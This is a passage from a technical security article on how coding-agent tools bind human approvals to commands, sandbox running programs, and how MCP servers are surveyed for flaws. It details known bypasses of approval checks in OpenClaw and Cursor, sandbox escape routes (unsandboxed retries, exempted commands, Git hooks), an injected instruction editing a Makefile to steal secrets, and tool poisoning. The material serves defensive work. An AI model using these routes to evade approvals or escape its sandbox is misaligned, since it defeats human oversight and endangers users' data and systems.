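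Two more script runners, tsx and jiti, were still missing from the list. According to OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), published on 13 March, OpenClaw took no snapshot if it didn't recognise a runner, and without a snapshot it skipped the final check before running the command. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27159* (2026), published the same day, describes a similar gap for interpreter commands in which OpenClaw couldn't identify a single script file. Version 2026.3.11 refuses to run an approved interpreter command unless it can tie the approval to exactly one local file.

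Even this rule depends on recognising an interpreter. In April, the developers had to add busybox and toybox, which each contain many small Unix tools and use their arguments to choose which one to run. OSV's *CVE-2026-43530* (2026) records that these programs could hide which tool would run. Version 2026.4.12 treats them as script runners and refuses the unsafe forms, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a security company's copy of the advisory. A safer default would list the programs known not to run the files in their arguments, and require a snapshot of the files for every other program. An unrecognised interpreter would then cause an extra refusal instead of a security hole.

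The last fault in the series concerned the arguments themselves. A shell wrapper is a command that starts a shell to run another command, as in `sh -c "git status"`. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026), dated 2 July, reports that OpenClaw could approve one argument list for a shell wrapper and build another for execution. Version 2026.5.18 fixed this. In a related fault that Corgea lists, the code that approved a command and the code that ran it could parse combined shell options differently. (A shell accepts `-e -c` and `-ec` as the same two options.)

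Both faults came from working out the arguments twice, which the stored plan was supposed to have prevented nearly three months earlier. As with URLs, the tool should parse a command once, whatever its form, and pass the result to the operating system.

### What the record has to contain

An approval should also record the command's environment variables. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc* (2026) lists variables, such as `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`, that can make a permitted tool start a helper program chosen by someone else. Up to version 2026.2.25, a caller with an approval identifier could reuse the approval with different variables. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) describes the repair, which adds a hash of the environment to the approval and rejects approvals that lack this information. Older code had fallen back to a looser comparison when it was missing. A hash is a short value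 computed from data, and with a function such as SHA-256 it is infeasible to find different data with the same hash.

But the code that recorded the environment variables handled their names differently from the code that ran the command. Before version 2026.4.2, some variables with Windows-compatible names could reach the program without being recorded, according to OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026). A tool can avoid this mismatch by storing the complete environment and starting the program with only the stored variables.

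The record also has to specify where the command may run, because the same command may be harmless on a test machine and destructive on a company's main server. OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) explains that before version 2026.2.23, someone could use an approval meant for one node on a different node.

A person can only approve what the prompt shows. OpenClaw removed spaces from the ends of arguments before displaying a command, but ran the original arguments. On Unix, a file name that ends in a space is different from the same name without it, so OpenClaw could start a different program from the one shown. OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) lists 2026.2.25 as the fixed version. OpenClaw's prompt also showed only the inner command when a command ran inside a shell wrapper. The person might see `jq --version` while OpenClaw started a local file called `env`, which could contain any code.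 According to OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026), OpenClaw has tied approvals to the exact argument list since version 2026.3.11 and shows the inner command only as an extra preview.

The tool shouldn't identify a command by joining its arguments with spaces either. Both of these lists become `cat a b`:

```
["cat", "a b"]        one file, with a space in its name
["cat", "a", "b"]     two files
```

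Before hashing a list, the tool should encode it in a form that keeps the arguments separate, such as JSON.

Putting these requirements together, a record for one script might look like this:

```
machine       build-2
requester     agent "main", session 41
program       /usr/bin/dash
arguments     ["sh", FILE-1, "september"]
directory     /work/project   (device 2049, inode 7781)
environment   PATH=/usr/bin:/bin   LANG=C.UTF-8
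FILE-1        report.sh   SHA-256 51d0...
expires       14:30, one use
```

On Debian, `sh` is usually a link to the dash shell, so the record contains dash's own path. It still keeps `sh` as the first argument because some programs, including busybox, behave differently depending on the name they start under. The device and inode numbers identify a directory on disk regardless of its path. `FILE-1` marks where the tool will insert the checked script.

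The record doesn't include the program's hash because only an administrator can change `/usr/bin/dash`, and the agent doesn't run as one. If the program were in a folder the agent could write to, the record would need the hash too.

The record includes the requester so that another agent or session can't use the approval. The tool also has to check who is approving. Before version 2026.2.2, a client without approval rights could approve a pending command by sending `/approve` as a chat message. Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* explains that the chat feature passed the decision through an internal client that had those rights, which makes this another confused deputy. The agent's account should never have the right to approve the agent's requests.

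### One script from request to execution

Suppose an agent asks to run `sh ./report.sh september` in `/work/project` at 14:00. The tool handles the request as follows:

1. It finds `sh` through a fixed PATH, resolves the links, and gets `/usr/bin/dash`.
2. It opens the directory and the script, makes a copy of the script, and hashes the copy.
3. It builds a fresh environment, sets the expiry time, and stores the record.
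4. It shows a person the full command, the machine, the directory and the text of the copied script.
5. At 14:12, the person approves the request. The tool confirms that this person may do so and attaches the decision to the stored record.
6. The tool checks the expiry time and marks the approval as used, so that a second request can't run the command again.
7. It opens the script again, makes another private copy, and compares that copy's hash with the one in the record.
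8. It starts dash with the stored arguments and environment, in the stored directory, and gives it the copy it has just checked.

The person sees the copied text in step 4, so an edit made while the prompt is open can't put one version on the screen and another hash in the record. Several things could change between 14:00 and 14:12:

| Change during the wait | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent edits `report.sh` | The hashes differ, so the tool refuses |
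| Someone puts another `sh` earlier in PATH | Dash still runs, because the record has its full path |
| Someone replaces `/work/project` with a link to another folder | The inode number differs, so the tool refuses |
| The caller adds an environment variable | The program never receives it |
| Nobody answers until 14:31 | The request has expired |

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation, its gateway similarly rejects a run if the caller changes the command, directory, agent or session after requesting approval. OpenClaw also denies the run if the recorded script has changed.

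A tool could instead keep the first copy and run that, which would be just as safe. But if the agent has edited the script since then, it probably expects the new version to run, so a refusal with a clear error is less confusing.

### Pinning files on Linux

Steps 2 and 7 depend on opening the right file. Linux has long had an option, `O_NOFOLLOW`, that makes opening a file fail if the last part of its path is a symbolic link. Linux still follows links in parent directories, and a link of that kind got past OpenClaw's first repair.

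The system call `openat2`, added in Linux 5.6, has stricter options. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* documents two that suit an approved script:

- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses a link in any part of the path.
- `RESOLVE_BENEATH` refuses a path that leads outside a chosen directory, for example through `..` or an absolute link.

The kernel applies these rules while it looks up the path, so there is no gap between checking the path and opening it. If the kernel can't verify that a `..` stayed inside the directory, perhaps because another process was moving folders, it returns an error. The tool can retry a few times and refuse if the error persists.

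Refusing every link would be too strict for some paths. On many Linux systems, `/bin` is a link, so the tool resolves the program's links once, in step 1, and stores the final path. For the script, a project that uses links internally could use `RESOLVE_BENEATH` alone, which permits relative links that stay inside the directory.

The call returns a file descriptor, which the tool should use for everything else it does with the file so that nothing looks up the path again. For compiled programs, Linux has the function `fexecve`, which starts a program from a descriptor instead of a path. *fexecve.3*, Debian's copy of the manual page, says the function is meant to let a caller verify a program's contents before running it.

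Scripts need slightly different treatment because an interpreter has to read them. Programmers usually mark descriptors "close-on-exec" so that they don't leak into the next program. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual, a script started through `fexecve` with that mark set fails, because the descriptor has closed by the time the interpreter tries to read it. The tool can instead start the interpreter itself, leave the descriptor open, and give the interpreter a path such as `/dev/fd/3`, which refers to descriptor 3.

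### When another program writes to the same file

A descriptor keeps referring to the same file, but the contents of that file can change. Some editors save by writing into the existing file, so anyone reading through the descriptor gets the new text. Many others write a new file and rename it over the old one, so the descriptor still leads to the old contents.

Hashing a script through a file descriptor and then running it from the same descriptor still leaves a gap between check and use, because another process can write to the script after the tool computes the hash and before the shell reads the file. Shells such as bash also read a script gradually as they run it, so an edit made after the first lines have run can still affect later ones. Debian's manual page for `fexecve` describes this gap and recommends file permissions that stop malicious users from modifying the file. That works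 for programs in `/usr/bin`, but an agent has to be able to write to the scripts it is developing.

The tool can solve this by running a private copy. On Linux, it can create a file that exists only in memory, with the system call `memfd_create`, and then seal it. Once the seals are in place, the kernel refuses to let any process change the file's contents or length, including the process that created it. In outline:

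```
dir = open("/work/project")            # as a directory
refuse unless dir has the recorded device and inode numbers

src = openat2(dir, "report.sh", read only,
              RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS)
refuse unless src is an ordinary file

copy = memfd_create("script", allow sealing)
write the contents of src into copy
seal copy against writing, growing, shrinking and new seals
refuse unless sha256(copy) == the recorded hash

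start /usr/bin/dash in dir with the recorded arguments,
      replacing FILE-1 with the /dev/fd path of copy
```

The tool has to copy the script, seal the copy and then hash it, in that order. If it hashed `src` before copying it, someone could change the script between those steps, and the copy would contain text that nobody had checked. If it hashed the copy before sealing it, another process running as the same user might still be able to change the copy after the hash, because Linux exposes a process's open files under `/proc`. An attacker can still edit `src` while the tool is copying it, but the copy will then have the wrong hash.

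If someone deletes a directory, the file system may give its inode number to a new directory, so a matching number doesn't prove that the directory is the same. The tool can prevent this reuse by keeping the original directory open while the request is waiting.

Systems without sealed memory files can instead use a private folder, which must belong to a different user account from the agent's. Marking a file read-only isn't enough, because the file's owner can make it writable again.

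Running a copy breaks some scripts. A script that uses its own path to find other files in its folder will get `/dev/fd/3` instead of `/work/project/report.sh`, and a Python program may fail to import other files in its folder. For these, the tool can copy the entire project into a read-only folder and run the script there under its usual name.

### What the record leaves unbound

The hash covers only `report.sh`, not the files it loads. If the script contains the line `. ./settings.sh`, the shell also runs `settings.sh`, whose contents nobody approved. A Python program can import dozens of modules, a JavaScript program can load hundreds of packages, and what either one loads can be determined while it runs. OpenClaw calls its file binding "best-effort" for this reason.

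For code in a Git repository, the tool can use one hash, the commit identifier, which depends on every file in the commit. The tool can record the identifier, put a clean copy of that commit in a read-only folder, and run the script there. This covers `settings.sh` if it is part of the commit. It doesn't cover packages installed elsewhere on the machine, but a container image with a recorded hash can include them.

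A hash of local files doesn't cover content downloaded later. An approved script may download a program and run it, and the server can send a different program each time. The command `npx some-package` has the same problem if it fetches the newest version. If the script checks the download against a hash written in the script, whoever approves the script also approves that hash. Without that check, the approver is trusting whoever controls the server.

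Data can also change what an approved command does. A clean-up script that deletes every file named in a list will delete different files if the list changes. The tool could hash the list as well, but it can't work out from the script's text which files to hash, so the person requesting or approving the command has to name them.

### Approvals that last

Many tools let a person approve something permanently, with a button such as "always allow". The code editor Cursor did this for the commands that start MCP servers. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security firm Check Point found that Cursor tied the approval only to the server's name.

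The researchers put a harmless entry in a project's configuration file. When the victim opened the project, Cursor asked about the entry, and the victim approved it. The researchers then changed the command but kept the entry's name. Cursor ran the new command every time the victim opened the project, without asking again.

The attacker needed write access to a shared repository or to the file on the victim's own machine, according to Cursor's advisory as quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). Anyone who could change a team's shared project could therefore run commands on the computer of every colleague who had approved the original entry.

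Charikov and colleagues reported the fault on 16 July 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July without mentioning the fault in the release notes, but the researchers tested it and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected.

Asking for approval again is the right response when an entry changes, but comparing entries can't detect every change. If the entry runs `python myapp.py` and `myapp.py` is in the same repository, an attacker can edit the script without changing the entry. To detect that, the editor would also have to record a hash of the script, and that hash wouldn't detect changes to the modules the script imports.

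OpenClaw's standing approvals have a similar limit. When someone chooses "allow always", OpenClaw saves an entry containing a pattern for the program's path and, optionally, a pattern for its arguments. The documented fields don't include a hash of the program. One example entry has the path pattern `~/Projects/**/bin/rg`, in which `**` stands for any series of folders. An agent that can write to `~/Projects` could create a file called `rg` in a matching folder, and the entry would permit it. The example also has no argument pattern, so it permits `rg` with any arguments.

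OpenClaw handles some wrappers more carefully, such as the Unix program `timeout`, which runs another program and stops it after a set time. If someone permanently approves a command that begins with `timeout`, OpenClaw saves the path of the inner program, because trusting `timeout` itself would permit every program it can start. If OpenClaw can't safely work out the inner program, it saves nothing.

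A standing approval should contain most of the same fields as a single one, but it can leave out the session and the one-use limit, and it can expire later. A standing approval that nobody has used for a month is a good candidate for removal, and OpenClaw's interface shows when each one last matched a command.

### How strict should the binding be?

Tying approvals to file contents can produce a lot of prompts. Suppose an agent writes five scripts and revises each one eight times, running it after every change. If approvals depend on a script's contents, a person has to answer

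5 × (1 + 8) = 45

prompts, compared with five if they depend only on its path. By the 40th, the person probably isn't reading the script, and an approval from someone who hasn't read the script gives little protection, however precisely the tool records it.

Strict approval rules can also lead people to turn approvals off. OpenClaw won't run a package's test script on a single approval, because it can't identify one file to record. For such commands, it suggests a sandbox, a separate machine, or a trusted allowlist if the user accepts the broader risk. The allowlist is the weakest option because it also permits future versions of the code, which the user didn't ask for. A developer who meets too many refusals may well use OpenClaw's `yolo` preset, which turns off approval prompts on the local machine with one command.

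An editor can avoid some prompts without weakening the link between an approval and its command. Cursor's rule about added spaces is safe but stricter than necessary. The editor could parse the entry, compare the program, arguments and environment with the approved ones, and ask only if one has changed. It would then have to start the server from that same parsed entry, because a second parser might read the file differently.

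The tool can also skip hashes for files that only trusted users can change, such as programs in protected system folders. The remaining prompts will mostly concern files the agent has written. For those, the tool can show the changes since the last approved version, which are much quicker to read than the full script.

A sandbox is usually better than an approval prompt for code that changes every few minutes, as it is for build and test tools. The agent can run its five scripts there as often as needed, and a person approves only the final version of each script, before it runs outside the sandbox. In the example, this reduces the number of prompts from 45 to five.

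## What can the operating system enforce once the program is running?

Earlier checks predict what a command will do from its text, its arguments and the files it names. The kernel can act on what the program actually tries to do, because the program must go through the kernel every time it opens a file or makes a connection. A sandbox can block the attempt as it happens, even if a guard or a person has already approved the command.

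Suppose the guard approves `cat notes.txt`, but `notes.txt` is a link to a password file in the user's home directory. The guard has checked only a name inside the project. When the command runs, the kernel follows the link and applies the sandbox's rule for the password file. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code similarly explains that permission rules check a command's text before it runs, while the operating system restricts the running process, even if an allowed command "does more than its name suggests".

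The limits also apply to any process the command starts, so they suit build and test tools. But the kernel can't determine the purpose of a request. If a program is allowed to read a file and send data to a host, the kernel won't stop it from sending the file to that host.

### What each mechanism can control

| Mechanism | What it controls | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock (Linux) | Files by folder, and network ports | Tell apart two hosts on the same port |
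| Seatbelt (macOS) | Files, connections and messages to other applications | Judge the data in a permitted connection |
| seccomp filter (Linux) | Types of system call and their numeric arguments | Read a file's path |
| Network namespace (Linux) | The network interfaces and routes a process has | Choose between websites on a permitted route |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | Protect the host if the shared kernel has a flaw |
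| Virtual machine | A separate kernel and virtual hardware | Limit one program inside it without further rules |

**Landlock** lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. An agent's tool can use it just before it starts a command:

1. The tool lists the actions it wants to control, such as reading and writing files. Landlock will refuse all of these unless a rule permits them.
2. The tool opens each permitted folder and attaches a rule to the resulting file descriptor.
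3. It sets an option called `no_new_privs`, so that the process can't gain rights by starting a setuid program.
4. It applies the rules to itself and starts the command.

Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that every child process inherits these rules, and that a process can add restrictions later but never remove them.

Within one set of rules, Landlock permits an action if any rule along the file's path permits it. A rule that makes the whole home directory readable therefore can't have an exception for `~/.ssh`, so the tool has to permit narrower folders instead. A process can apply up to 16 sets, and all of them have to permit an action. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, a program also can't get around the rules by moving a file to a less restricted folder, because the kernel refuses a move that would give the file more access rights.

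Landlock's network rules contain only port numbers. A rule that permits port 443 permits every website, and one that permits port 80 also permits the AWS metadata service. Landlock couldn't restrict UDP, which most DNS queries use, until version 10 of its interface. On an older kernel, a program could leak data through DNS even if the tool had denied every TCP connection.

Salaün recommends using whatever protection the running kernel offers, and the example program continues without a sandbox if Landlock is missing. That suits an application trying to limit the damage from its own bugs. But an agent that skips approval prompts because it has a sandbox should refuse to run the command if Landlock is missing.

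**Seatbelt** is built into macOS, and Claude Code uses it there. Trail of Bits reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux. In Claude Code's sandbox, Seatbelt also blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another. If a developer permits them, a command can start other applications outside the sandbox.

**seccomp** filters system calls by their number and arguments. It can block a whole type of operation, such as debugging another process. It can't permit one file and refuse another, because the path argument to `open()` is a pointer to the program's memory, which the filter can't read.

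A **network namespace** gives a process its own set of network interfaces. If the only interface is loopback, the process can't connect directly to any other machine. The operator adds one route to a proxy, which allows or blocks connections by host name.

**Containers** combine several kinds of namespace, usually with a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processor use. According to the Linux kernel documentation, namespaces weren't designed for access control, and their complexity can cause security problems. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a failure in runc, the program that starts many containers. runc leaked a file descriptor for a host folder into the container, and a crafted container could use it to reach the host's files (CVE-2024-21626).

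Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before applying the rules, so the tool should close every inherited file that the command doesn't need.

**Virtual machines** have their own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the machine from its host. But if the operator shares a folder of credentials with the virtual machine, the attacker can read them without getting past the hypervisor. In 2026, agents from more than one developer reached systems outside their test environments, so what an agent could do with its access inside the sandbox also matters.

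### When a supervisor checks a system call

A seccomp filter can't read a path, but it can refer the call to another process, called the supervisor. The kernel pauses the program while the supervisor reads the path from the program's memory. If the supervisor lets the call continue, the kernel reads the path from the same memory again.

This creates another check-use gap. In the example below, the program has two threads, which run at the same time and share memory:

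| Step | What happens | Path in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first thread asks to open a file, and the kernel pauses it | `/work/project/notes.txt` |
| 2 | The supervisor reads the path and approves it | `/work/project/notes.txt` |
| 3 | The second thread changes the path | `/home/ana/private.txt` |
| 4 | The supervisor tells the kernel to continue | `/home/ana/private.txt` |
| 5 | The kernel reads the path and opens the file | `/home/ana/private.txt` |

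Even when a supervisor's rule is correct, the kernel can open a different file from the one the supervisor checked, because the program can change the path in memory after the check. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* therefore warns that seccomp's user-space notification feature "must not be used to make security policy decisions". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added the warning after a report from Jann Horn of Google. A supervisor may let a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism would block an unsafe version of it.

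The supervisor can also read the wrong data. If the paused program ends, Linux may give its process ID to another process before the supervisor opens the memory. A signal can interrupt the call, after which the program may reuse that part of its memory. Linux man-pages therefore advises supervisors to check, after each read and before using the data, that the call is still waiting.

A supervisor can avoid the race by opening the file itself instead of telling the kernel to continue the program's call. It copies the path once, checks the copy, opens the file and passes the file descriptor to the program, which Linux has supported since version 5.9. This is the same kind of pinning that protects an approved script. But the supervisor often has more rights than the program, so it can become a confused deputy and open files the program shouldn't reach. To prevent this, it has to look up the path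 as the program would, using the program's working directory and view of the file system, and refuse those files.

Landlock decides inside the kernel whether a program may open a file. The kernel copies the path into its own memory, which the program can't change, and looks up the file. It then checks that file against the rules and, if they allow it, opens the same file. Another thread therefore can't substitute a different path between the check and the opening.

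Making the decision in the kernel also prevents a mismatch between the supervisor's path lookup and the kernel's. A supervisor that checks paths has to reproduce how the kernel handles links, mounted folders and working directories. Linux kernel documentation lists race conditions and errors in reproducing the kernel's behaviour as reasons not to enforce these limits in an ordinary process.

### A sandbox for a coding agent

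A coding agent needs to edit one project, run its tests and install packages. It usually doesn't need the user's passwords or a direct connection to the internet. This policy gives it the access it needs:

```
/work/project           read and write
  .git/config           read only
  .git/hooks            read only
  the agent's settings  read only
/usr and /lib           read and execute
/etc/ssl                read only
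private temp folder     read and write
home directory          no access
environment             PATH, LANG and the proxy's address
network                 no direct route; one relay to the proxy
proxy                   permits packages.library.test, port 443
on any setup error      refuse to run the command
```

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

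Some files inside the project need protection because programs outside the sandbox act on them later. If a sandboxed command could add a Git hook, Git would run the hook outside the sandbox, with the developer's full rights, the next time the developer made a commit.

Now suppose the guard wrongly allows `make report`. An injected instruction has led the agent to change the project's `Makefile`, and the command now looks for secrets and tries to send them out:

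| What the command tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read a private key from the home directory | The kernel refuses |
| Read an API key from the environment | The environment has no key |
| Connect directly to a stranger's server | The process has no route |
| Leak a word through a DNS lookup | The process can't reach a DNS server |
| Ask the proxy to connect to `other.example` | The proxy refuses the host |
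| Add a program to `.git/hooks` | The kernel refuses |
| Delete the project's source files | The command succeeds |
| Upload the source files to a permitted host | The command succeeds if the host accepts them |

The sandbox doesn't need to recognise the attack to enforce the limits in the first six rows. The same limits would apply if the developer had made a mistake in the `Makefile`.

The last two attempts succeed because the agent needs those permissions for its ordinary work. Backups can restore the deleted files, but they must be stored outside the project, since the command could also delete the project's Git history. Rashidi describes a research system, DeltaBox, that saves only the differences between states and can restore an earlier one in less than 10 milliseconds.

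Preventing the upload is harder. The operator can choose a package server that allows only downloads, or copy the packages into the sandbox beforehand and remove the network route. If the agent has to use a general site such as GitHub, it may be able to send private code to a stranger's repository.

### Using a credential without revealing it

When the agent has to log in, for example to push a commit, the operator can keep the credential in the proxy instead of giving it to the command.

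Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real credential, which it calls masking. The proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real credential in requests to permitted hosts. The proxy has to decrypt `https` traffic to do this. AWS requests contain a signature calculated from their contents, so the proxy also signs them again with the real key.

Masking prevents a command from copying the key, but the command can still use the account while it runs. The web version of Claude Code restricts Git further. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Git runs in the sandbox with its own limited credential. A proxy checks that credential and the requested operation, including whether a push goes to the configured branch, and only then attaches the real token. This would stop an injected instruction from pushing to a different branch.

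One of masking's defaults is unsafe for this purpose. An operator can give Claude Code a pattern that finds the secret within a file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file unmasked, and on Linux the command can read it. The operator should choose the `deny` setting for any file that might contain a real secret.

### Claude Code's defaults

Claude Code supports most of the example policy, but Anthropic's 2026 documentation describes looser defaults:

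| Situation | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| A new installation | The sandbox is off | `enabled: true` |
| The sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | `failIfUnavailable: true` |
| A command fails in the sandbox | Claude may retry it outside | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` |
| A command reads files | It can read almost the whole disk | `denyRead` for private folders |
| A command contacts a new host | In manual use, Claude Code asks the user | `strictAllowlist: true` |

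By default, commands can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even in those folders, the sandbox protects Git hooks and Claude Code's own settings.

The sandbox's main attraction is convenience. In its auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, since the operating system limits what they can do. The default behavior when the sandbox fails then matters more, because a user who relies on the sandbox may have stopped reading commands closely, and a missing package on Linux could mean there is no sandbox at all.

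For a project in `/work/project`, an operator could start Claude Code with these settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"] },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["packages.library.test"]
    }
  }
}
```

If the project is inside the home directory, the operator also has to make the project folder readable. An example in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* does this with `allowRead`. Sandboxed commands inherit environment variables, so the operator should remove secrets from the environment or list them under `sandbox.credentials`. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide.

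The agent may be working on a stranger's repository, which could contain settings that loosen the sandbox. Claude Code 2.1.285 and later ignores those repository settings if the operator turns off retries in a settings file passed with the `--settings` option.

These settings still cover only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, web tools and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. For example, a `denyRead` entry stops `cat` from reading a key but doesn't stop the built-in Read tool, which follows the permission rules instead. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its separate sandbox program to put everything behind one boundary.

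The proxy also has a gap that matters on company networks, because whoever controls a permitted domain could point it at an internal server. The proxy connects if a permitted host name resolves to another machine on a private network, such as 10.0.0.5. This lets developers use internal sites. Since version 2.1.284, the proxy has refused permitted host names that resolve only to loopback or link-local addresses, or to the machine's own addresses. Before that version, it connected to whatever address the name resolved to.

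### What breaks, and how people get around it

Restrictions break some ordinary tools, and Anthropic lists many of them:

- Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox.
- Most database programs and plain `ssh` ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to a permitted host.
- On macOS, Git can't use SSH to reach a remote repository, and some programs written in Go fail to verify TLS certificates.
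- On Linux, a command can't connect directly to a development server running outside the sandbox.
- `git merge` and `git checkout` fail if they need to replace a protected file.

The sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so Claude Code runs commands there without it. Anthropic suggests using a Linux environment inside Windows instead.

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user normally sees a prompt, but an existing permission can approve the retry without one. For example, if the user has permitted `curl *` to avoid routine prompts, Claude Code can run any `curl` command without asking outside the sandbox, where its network limits don't apply.

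Developers can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox through `excludedCommands`. Claude Code again checks the command's text, comparing it with these entries, but it handles many uncertain cases safely. A command stays in the sandbox if it contains a substitution or shares a line with a command that no entry covers.

An exact match can still be dangerous. `docker compose` takes instructions from a project file that the agent can edit. If a developer exempts the command from the sandbox, the agent can use it to do things that its sandboxed shell commands can't.

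If a tool needs one more folder or host, the operator can usually give the sandbox access to just that one. If the tool can't work in the sandbox at all, running the whole agent in a virtual machine with no personal files is safer than letting the tool run outside the sandbox on the developer's computer.

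## How common are these faults, and how are the checks tested?

It is still unclear how many agents and tool servers have the faults described so far. Several large surveys mostly count other weaknesses, such as passwords left in code. Collections of known cases show that the same faults keep appearing in unrelated software, but they can't be used to estimate how common the faults are because they contain only software in which someone found one. Operators can learn more about their own agent by testing it.

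### Surveys of tool servers

One early survey of MCP servers sounds larger than it was. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers. They took 343 from Anthropic's public list and found the other 1,556 by searching GitHub for programs that import the official libraries. They then scanned far fewer:

| Stage | Servers | Flagged |
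|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,899 | Not scanned at this stage |
| Had at least ten stars on GitHub; scanned with SonarQube | 583 | 42 (7.2%) |
| Random sample of the 583, scanned with mcp-scan | 73 | 4 (5.5%) |

SonarQube reads source code without running it and looks for known mistakes. The other scanner, mcp-scan, looks for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. The random sample had 83 servers, but the scan failed on ten, leaving 73. A result of four out of 73 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 1.5% and 13%. Rashidi's July 2026 review repeats both percentages as findings about all 1,899 servers.

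Neither percentage estimates how many fetch tools or command guards are unsafe. SonarQube found eight kinds of vulnerability, and none was SSRF or command injection. The most common, exposed credentials, appeared in 3.6% of servers. Hasan and colleagues suspect that the scanners missed a lot, partly because an earlier study had found security issues in 46% of Python packages.

They required ten stars to leave out toy projects, but popular servers aren't necessarily safer. The security vendor TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* compared the security issues in 9,695 servers with their popularity, activity and verification badges, and found that none reliably indicated security. Servers with a badge had nearly as many issues on average as those without one.

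Scanners also raise false alarms. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a manual review of 41 servers, chosen at random from 377 that its scanner had flagged in one registry. The researchers counted an alarm as correct if a tool's parameter reached a dangerous function without any validation. This is a sensible way to confirm that a check is missing, but it doesn't cover checks that can be bypassed, which was the problem in many of the URL guards described earlier. It also can't reveal faults in servers that the scanner didn't flag.

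*Exposed by Design* (2026) contacted live servers instead of reading code. Of the servers it audited, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. This figure is hard to interpret, because a server may check an API key instead or offer only public data. The audit also found 687 tool instances that could run shell commands without any access controls, though a single server with many such tools can raise that count considerably.

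These counts also go out of date quickly. In the same study, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between two measurements about three days apart. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, calls their weaknesses "mundane" and their instability "structural". A clean scan of a server is therefore weak evidence about the code that may run under the same name a few months later.

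Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a study that measured command denylists more directly. It collected 1,709 real denylists from GitHub, used a language model to propose ways around each one, and ran the proposals in a sandbox to confirm that they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. This agrees with Adversa AI's survey of command guards, which covered far fewer examples. However, ShellSieve tested only the lists, and some agents that use them may also have a sandbox.

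### What collections of cases can show

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) shows how researchers build such a collection. They searched the US vulnerability database for "MCP" in February 2026 and kept the 35 of 116 entries that concerned open-source MCP servers. After also searching security advisories and issue reports, they had 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, but the collection could include only servers that someone had examined.

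*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 24 CVE records, which are public entries for known vulnerabilities, and found them concentrated in injection and access control. In most cases, a tool's arguments reached a system call. Developers can therefore start testing by tracing each argument from the tool call to where the program uses it. The concentration may partly reflect which faults researchers know how to find.

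The security company Akamai used an AI-assisted tool to review about 300 official MCP servers, and describes vulnerabilities in three projects. None involves SSRF or starting a program, but two resemble the failures of command guards:

- **Apache Doris:** The server checked only the first part of a database query. It also added the database name to the query without checking it, so a caller could put further commands there.
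- **Apache Pinot:** The server accepted any query that began with `SELECT`, and its HTTP mode required no login.
- **Alibaba RDS:** Anyone who could reach the server could search its descriptions of database tables. Alibaba decided not to fix this.

Akamai calls the three "representative samples" of a broader problem but doesn't report how many of the 300 servers had faults, so the fault rate can't be assumed to be 1%. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the official servers that Hasan and colleagues scanned. The two groups of servers may differ, but Akamai's findings are a reason not to treat a clean SonarQube scan as proof of safety.

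The best evidence that SSRF recurs in unrelated software comes from the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. According to Stanciuc, he reported the flaw to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and all five fixed it.

CVE-2026-14540, a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. A caller supplied only a path, but a specially written path could send the request to another destination. The HTTP client didn't check the destination's IP address or restrict redirects. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding.

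A JPMorgan server had two fetch tools. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL it received. JPMorgan had copied the component from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's URL, so the flaw wasn't in the original code.

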